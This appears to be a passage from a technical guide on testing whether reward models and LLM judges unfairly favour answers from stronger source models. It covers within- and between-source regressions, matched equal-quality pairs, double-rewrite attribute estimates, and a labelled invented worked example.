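Economists have long faced a similar problem with farm data, where the farm corresponds to the source in preference data. A farm with good soil may hire more workers and also harvest more, so comparing different farms exaggerates what an extra worker adds. Comparing one farm with itself in different years avoids this, because the soil stays the same.

Mundlak (1978), in *On the Pooling of Time Series and Cross Section Data*, proposed adding each group's average to the regression. With checked quality as the explanatory variable, one version of this is

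reward = a + β_W × (quality − source's average quality) + β_B × (source's average quality) + error

The within-source slope, β_W, is how much the reward rises when a model writes a better answer than it usually does. The between-source slope, β_B, is how much a source's average reward rises with its average quality. *A New View on Panel Econometrics* (2015) notes that this regression gives both slopes at once, and that a regression that ignores groups gives a weighted average of them. In the earlier worked example, utility rose by 0.3 per 100 words within each model and by 0.8 between models, and the misleading slope of 0.55 was the average of the two.

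If β_B equals β_W, better sources score higher by as much as their checked quality predicts, so this test gives no reason to correct for source. Stata, a maker of statistics software, describes an equivalent test that uses a regression with both quality and the source's average quality. The coefficient on the average is β_B − β_W, and the engineer tests whether it is zero.

If the between-source slope (β_B) exceeds the within-source slope (β_W), strong sources may be getting undeserved credit, or they may have virtues that the quality measure omits. Noise in the quality measure can also cause the gap, because it flattens β_W more than β_B. With only two sources, β_B depends on just two averages, so the engineer can't tell a general pattern from one unusual model. With 20, a source that lies far above the line, as Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO did in CHARM's comparison with Elo ratings, is worth investigating.

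A low within-source slope is a warning even if the sources are in the right order. *V₀* (2026) describes a similar failure in models that predict whether a policy will solve a prompt. A predictor that learned only which policies are strong would compare policies well, but it would do no better than chance at separating the prompts a given policy solves from those it doesn't. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter reward model with strong accuracy on fixed data gave nearly constant scores within each group of four answers from the policy. A 1.7-billion-parameter reward model gave more varied scores and trained a better policy. The comparison of score variation covers only eight groups, but it is easy to repeat.

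With many sources, it is often convenient to use a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each source its own baseline and can also let slopes vary between groups. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* applies one to 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, written by 23 models. Each of the 23 has its own baseline, and the effects of features such as length can vary across 480 pairs of models. The estimated baselines rank the models much as their Elo ratings do (correlation 0.92), which suggests that the baselines capture most of the difference in general strength.

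After controlling for source, length had little effect on the human votes. When the first answer's length advantage grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning fell by 1.2 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. With three of the language model judges, the same increase in length advantage raised the answer's chance of winning by 9 to 11 points.

The same study also analysed 169 pairs from a second dataset, all comparing GPT-4.1-mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The regression for those pairs did not include source, and length raised the chance of a human vote by 21.4 points. The researchers suggest that differences in annotators, procedures and responses explain the contrast. Confounding by source could also explain it, and adding a variable for which model wrote the first answer would test this.

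Mixed-effects models usually assume that a source's baseline is unrelated to its features, which is false if stronger language models write longer answers. Adding each source's average for every feature as a predictor solves this problem. The method rests on an equivalence with fixed source baselines, which Baltagi and Wansbeek (2025) call one of the best-known results in their field in *The Basics of the Mundlak and Chamberlain Projections*. In the larger citation dataset, each language model appears about 1,000 times, so the assumption probably does little harm. As the researchers emphasise, the estimates are still associations, because an unmeasured factor could affect both a feature and the vote.

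### Pairs of equal quality

Matched pairs hold quality fixed more directly. The engineer takes prompts on which both models' answers are equally correct, keeps the pairs that are similar in length and formatting, and counts how often the reward model scores the strong model's answer higher. If the answers are equally good, a rate above 50% is evidence of bias. A bonus of 0.2 on the Bradley-Terry scale would produce a rate of 55%. With about 400 pairs, a 95% confidence interval around 55% just excludes 50%, but detecting a bias of this size 80% of the time takes about 800 pairs.

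Pairs that human raters called ties can also serve as matched pairs. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of language model judges, reports which answer the judge chose when annotators called a tie and the judge didn't. It chose the longer one 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. The engineer can make the same calculation for source by counting the strong model's wins. Because the rate varied so much by language, the engineer has reason to calculate it separately for different kinds of prompt.

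A reward gap between equally good answers is easier to interpret next to the gap between right and wrong ones. Malik and colleagues included this comparison in the Ties part of RewardBench 2, where questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow" have several right answers. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the margin between right and wrong exceeds the spread among the right answers. If source adds as much to the reward as correctness does, the bias is large even if wrong answers seldom score above right ones.

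The test can mislead when the measure of quality is coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a GPT-5 judge could score answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and about two thirds of pairs tied. The judge then compared the answers directly in 3,662 tied pairs where a reference standard favoured one answer. Its accuracy was 78.5%, so many of the ties had hidden real differences. If such differences usually favour the strong model, it will win more than half of the supposedly matched pairs even without any bias.

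Yang and colleagues checked their equal-quality pairs against human judgment. Three experts sorted 1,000 responses into groups of indistinguishable quality, and these groups agreed with the automatic matching on 79.8% of pairs in a deliberately difficult sample. The main conclusions also held when the researchers varied the allowed score difference from 0 to 0.75 points. Varying this tolerance is worthwhile, but it can't reveal qualities that the scores miss.

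A result near 50% also needs checking, since a judge that can't distinguish good answers from bad ones may show no bias. Yang and colleagues therefore tested each judge on pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points on the ten-point scale, and required at least 80% accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B had a measured bias of almost exactly zero, but it chose its own response in both presentation orders in only 0.7% of pairs. Its verdicts probably depended mostly on the order of the responses.

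### Pairs with one right and one wrong answer

To measure how much signal about correctness a correction removes, the engineer scores pairs of one right and one wrong answer before and after applying it, and checks how far accuracy falls. If the correction involves retraining, the engineer should repeat the retraining with several random seeds, because accuracy can change by chance.

The clearest test is whether the correction lowers accuracy on pairs of answers from the same source. Source can't help predict which of these answers is right, so if accuracy falls, the correction must have changed how the reward model scores the text. When the answers come from different sources, accuracy can fall just because the correction removed source as a clue. The answers collected by Frick and colleagues suit this test because they were checked for correctness.

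Those data also include a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably picks the longer answer. It was right in 46% of pairs on average and in only 31% of programming pairs. On such tasks, removing a preference for longer answers should reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all, and may improve it. Length could still indicate quality in open-ended answers, which these benchmarks don't cover.

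For pairs from different sources, the engineer should report accuracy separately for pairs where the strong model is right and pairs where the weak model is right. A correction that only shifts reward between the models raises one accuracy and lowers the other, while one that makes the reward model less sensitive to errors tends to lower both.

Even a perfect result on these pairs doesn't rule out a loss of quality signal, because outright errors are the easiest differences to detect. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave language model judges increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations. The judges' accuracy on pairs with one wrong answer stayed at or above 93%. They also built 100 pairs in which both final answers were right, but only the answer without citations gave a complete chain of evidence. Two annotators both preferred the complete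 answer in 91 of these pairs.

Under the second-strictest instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 79.0%, and both called the remaining comparisons ties. The strictest instruction, designed as a stress test, lowered GPT-5.5's rate to 2%. The judges had stopped rewarding citations but also stopped detecting missing evidence. An alternative procedure removed the citations while recording how complete each answer was, then compared the records. This raised all three judges' rates to between 97% and 100%.

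A reward model produces scores instead of verdicts, so a similar loss would appear as smaller score margins and more ranking errors. The engineer should therefore include both pairs where one response has an outright error and pairs with modest differences that people have confirmed, such as a missing step or a vaguer explanation.

### Rewriting the answers

In a rewriting test, the engineer puts the strong model's content in the weak model's style, and vice versa. If the reward changes when only the style does, style explains that part of the reward gap. But the language model doing the rewriting also makes changes that nobody asked for.

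Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. For an answer that has some attribute, such as headings, one rewrite removes it and a second restores it. RATE compares the two rewrites and ignores the original:

effect of the attribute = R(rewrite of the rewrite) − R(rewrite)

R is the reward. For an answer that lacks the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it, so the signs reverse. Removing headings from answers that have them may change the reward by a different amount than adding them to answers that lack them, so Reber and colleagues also estimate the two effects separately.

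One of their tests shows why a single rewrite isn't enough. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated the opening letter's effect on the reward, an effect that should be close to zero. One misspelled review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the corrected version to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero, because neither has typos.

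The cancellation depends on two assumptions. Let W be the attribute, Z the content that rewriting leaves alone, and ξ everything that the rewriter changes by accident. Reber and colleagues assume that the reward is a sum,

R = g(W, Z) + h(ξ)

and that the accidental changes follow the same distribution whichever way the attribute changes. The difference between the two rewrites is then g(1, Z) − g(0, Z), plus a difference in h that averages zero.

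Changing an answer's length can easily break the second assumption. Shortening an answer may delete a fact, and lengthening it again may not restore that fact or may add an invented one. The engineer should recheck correctness after each rewrite and have people confirm that the content is unchanged. An attribute may also not apply to some texts. When asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, GPT-4o added words such as "annoyingly" and "frustratingly".

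For some existing reward models, simple comparisons between answers with and without an attribute gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that apparent length bias may be mainly a product of such comparisons. They also examined a reward model that NCSOFT built to reduce biases found in FsfairX, including length bias. RATE's estimates showed a smaller improvement on length than the simple comparison did, and suggested that the model may have started to penalise complexity.

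These estimates measure what changes a reward, but not whether the change reflects better or worse quality, so the engineer should have people compare the same pairs of rewrites. If people and the reward model both prefer the longer version, the extra length may be useful.

To estimate the effect of source with RATE, the engineer rewrites the strong model's answer in the weak model's style and then back again. A source classifier can check whether the first rewrite resembles the weak model's writing. If the classifier still attributes it to the strong model, the rewrite didn't remove the strong model's signature, and a small estimated effect is weak evidence against source bias.

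A simpler check is to paraphrase every answer with the same model and measure the reward gap again. *Personalized RewardBench* does this for pairs of answers written by Gemini 3 Flash, which was instructed to follow a user's personal criteria in one answer and avoid them in the other. The concern was that the different instructions had left different stylistic traces. After Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct paraphrased the answers, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points.

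The benchmark's developers also trained classifiers on style alone, and these reached at most 65% accuracy. This is weaker evidence against a stylistic shortcut than the developers suggest, because the six reward models scored only between 60% and 68%. The paraphrase result is more convincing. However, a gap between sources that survives paraphrasing doesn't necessarily reflect quality, because paraphrasing hardly hid the source in the experiment by Sun and colleagues.

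### Unfamiliar sources and unmeasured quality

An engineer can test both a correction and a reward model by fitting them without one source, then repeating the matched-pair and right-or-wrong tests on that source's answers. The engineer should also run a control that leaves out the same number of answers, spread across all the sources. If accuracy falls more for the held-out source than in the control, the reward model has trouble with unfamiliar sources.

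The held-out source may be harder to judge, as Frick and colleagues expected of strong models. To separate this difficulty from unfamiliarity, the engineer can compare the reward model with one that was also trained on that source. Models from one family may share habits, so the engineer should hold out whole families where possible. Even if the reward model passes the test, the trained policy still needs to be checked. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports a negative correlation between reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 and the performance of the policies trained with them.

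None of these tests can rule out quality that nobody measured. Sensitivity analysis asks how much of it there would have to be to change the decision:

bias = gap between equally correct answers − credit deserved for unmeasured quality

Suppose the strong model wins 69% of pairs in which both answers are correct, a log-odds gap of 0.8. If its explanations are clearer and that clarity accounts for 0.3 of the gap, the bias is 0.5. If clarity accounts for the full 0.8, there is no bias. If the weak model's explanations are clearer, the bias is more than 0.8.

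The engineer can use measured qualities to judge which values are plausible. If the strong model's extra correct answers account for 0.6 of the source gap, unmeasured quality would have to matter more than correctness to explain all of the remaining 0.8. That is unlikely for arithmetic but quite possible for advice or fiction. The engineer can also add a new measure, such as expert ratings of clarity, and see how much the gap shrinks. If it shrinks a lot, that suggests other omitted qualities may matter too. The analysis should also cover a range of reliabilities for the quality score. If the best action is the same across all plausible values, the engineer can take it. Otherwise, the engineer needs better data.

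### From results to a decision

The tests lead to different actions depending on their combined results.

| Pattern of results | Action | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good answers win about equally often, the two quality slopes agree, and the reward model detects errors within each source | Leave the reward alone | Whether this holds for each kind of prompt |
| Equally good answers get similar scores, but the estimated effect of a feature changes when source enters the regression | Adjust for source when estimating that effect, and don't subtract the source coefficient | Whether the feature's effect is similar within every source |
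| The reward model favours a source more than a trusted quality measure does, and rewriting doesn't trace the excess to a feature | Calibrate the excess if the reward will compare sources | Whether the excess is similar across prompts, and whether errors within a source still lower the score |
| Rewriting shows that a feature changes the reward, but people see no difference in quality | Correct that feature, with its effect estimated within sources | Accuracy on modest quality differences as well as outright errors |
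| Quality hardly overlaps, source determines the labels, or plausible amounts of unmeasured quality lead to different decisions | Collect new data, such as more answers per prompt, checked answers or expert ratings | Whether the new data contain the missing comparisons |

More than one row can apply.

### An invented dataset

The following numbers are invented. The engineer wants to use the reward both to train the strong model further and to choose examples from a pool of both models' answers. Both models answered the same 1,000 prompts, and a program checked their answers. Both were right on 400 prompts, only the strong model on 400, only the weak model on 100, and neither on 100. The two models' answers therefore overlap enough in quality to run every test.

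| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Reward for a correct answer, within each source | +2.0 |
| Difference between the models' average rewards | 2.6 |
| Strong model's wins among equally correct answers, reward model | 88% |
| The same, raters | 71% |
| The same, experts comparing both answers in one plain style | 60% |
| Effect of the strong model's extra 200 words, from double rewrites | +1.0 |
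| Effect of its headings, from double rewrites | +0.6 |

The strong model is right 30 percentage points more often, which explains 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6 of the difference in average reward. The other 2.0 remains when the answers are equally correct and produces the 88% win rate in the table. The experts' 60% corresponds to a gap of 0.4, which suggests that the strong model's answers are also better in some other way, such as having clearer explanations. If the experts' choices and the reward are on the same scale, the remaining 1.6 does not reflect real quality.

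In the double rewrites, length and headings account for exactly 1.6. If the experts also saw no difference in quality between the long and short rewrites, or between those with and without headings, the results match the fourth row of the decision table, and the engineer should correct for those two features. The raters' 71% corresponds to a gap of 0.9, so they seem to share some of the preference for length and headings. Matching the reward to their votes would leave 0.5 of that preference in it.

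The next table compares this correction with two alternatives. For simplicity, every pair within a group has the same margin, and the rates are Bradley-Terry probabilities.

| Correction | Strong model's wins, equally correct answers | Accuracy when only the strong model is right | Accuracy when only the weak model is right | Accuracy on both kinds of pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 98% | 50% | 89% |
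| Subtract the average gap of 2.6 | 35% | 80% | 93% | 83% |
| Subtract 1.1 to match the raters | 71% | 95% | 75% | 91% |
| Correct length and headings | 60% | 92% | 83% | 90% |

Subtracting the average gap lowers accuracy by six points and makes the weak model win most comparisons between equally correct answers. Matching the raters gives the highest overall accuracy, but mainly because the strong model wrote the right answer in four fifths of these pairs, so giving it some undeserved credit helps predict which answer is right. An engineer who chose a correction by overall accuracy alone would keep part of the style bias.

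The two subtractions would also have no effect on training the strong model, which would still gain reward by writing longer answers with more headings. Correcting for these features removes that incentive and brings the win rate among equally correct answers to 60%, matching the experts' rate. A source gap of 1.0 remains, with 0.6 from correctness and 0.4 from the other qualities the experts recognised.

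The experts may have overlooked something useful in the longer answers. If the extra text contained material worth 0.3, the correction would remove that much real quality, and the strong model would win 60% of equally correct pairs when it should win 67%. This error is still much smaller than the original one. The correction would make these comparisons less accurate only if more than half of the 1.6 reflected real quality. If the experts disagreed about whether the longer versions were better, the engineer should collect more ratings of the rewrites before changing the reward.
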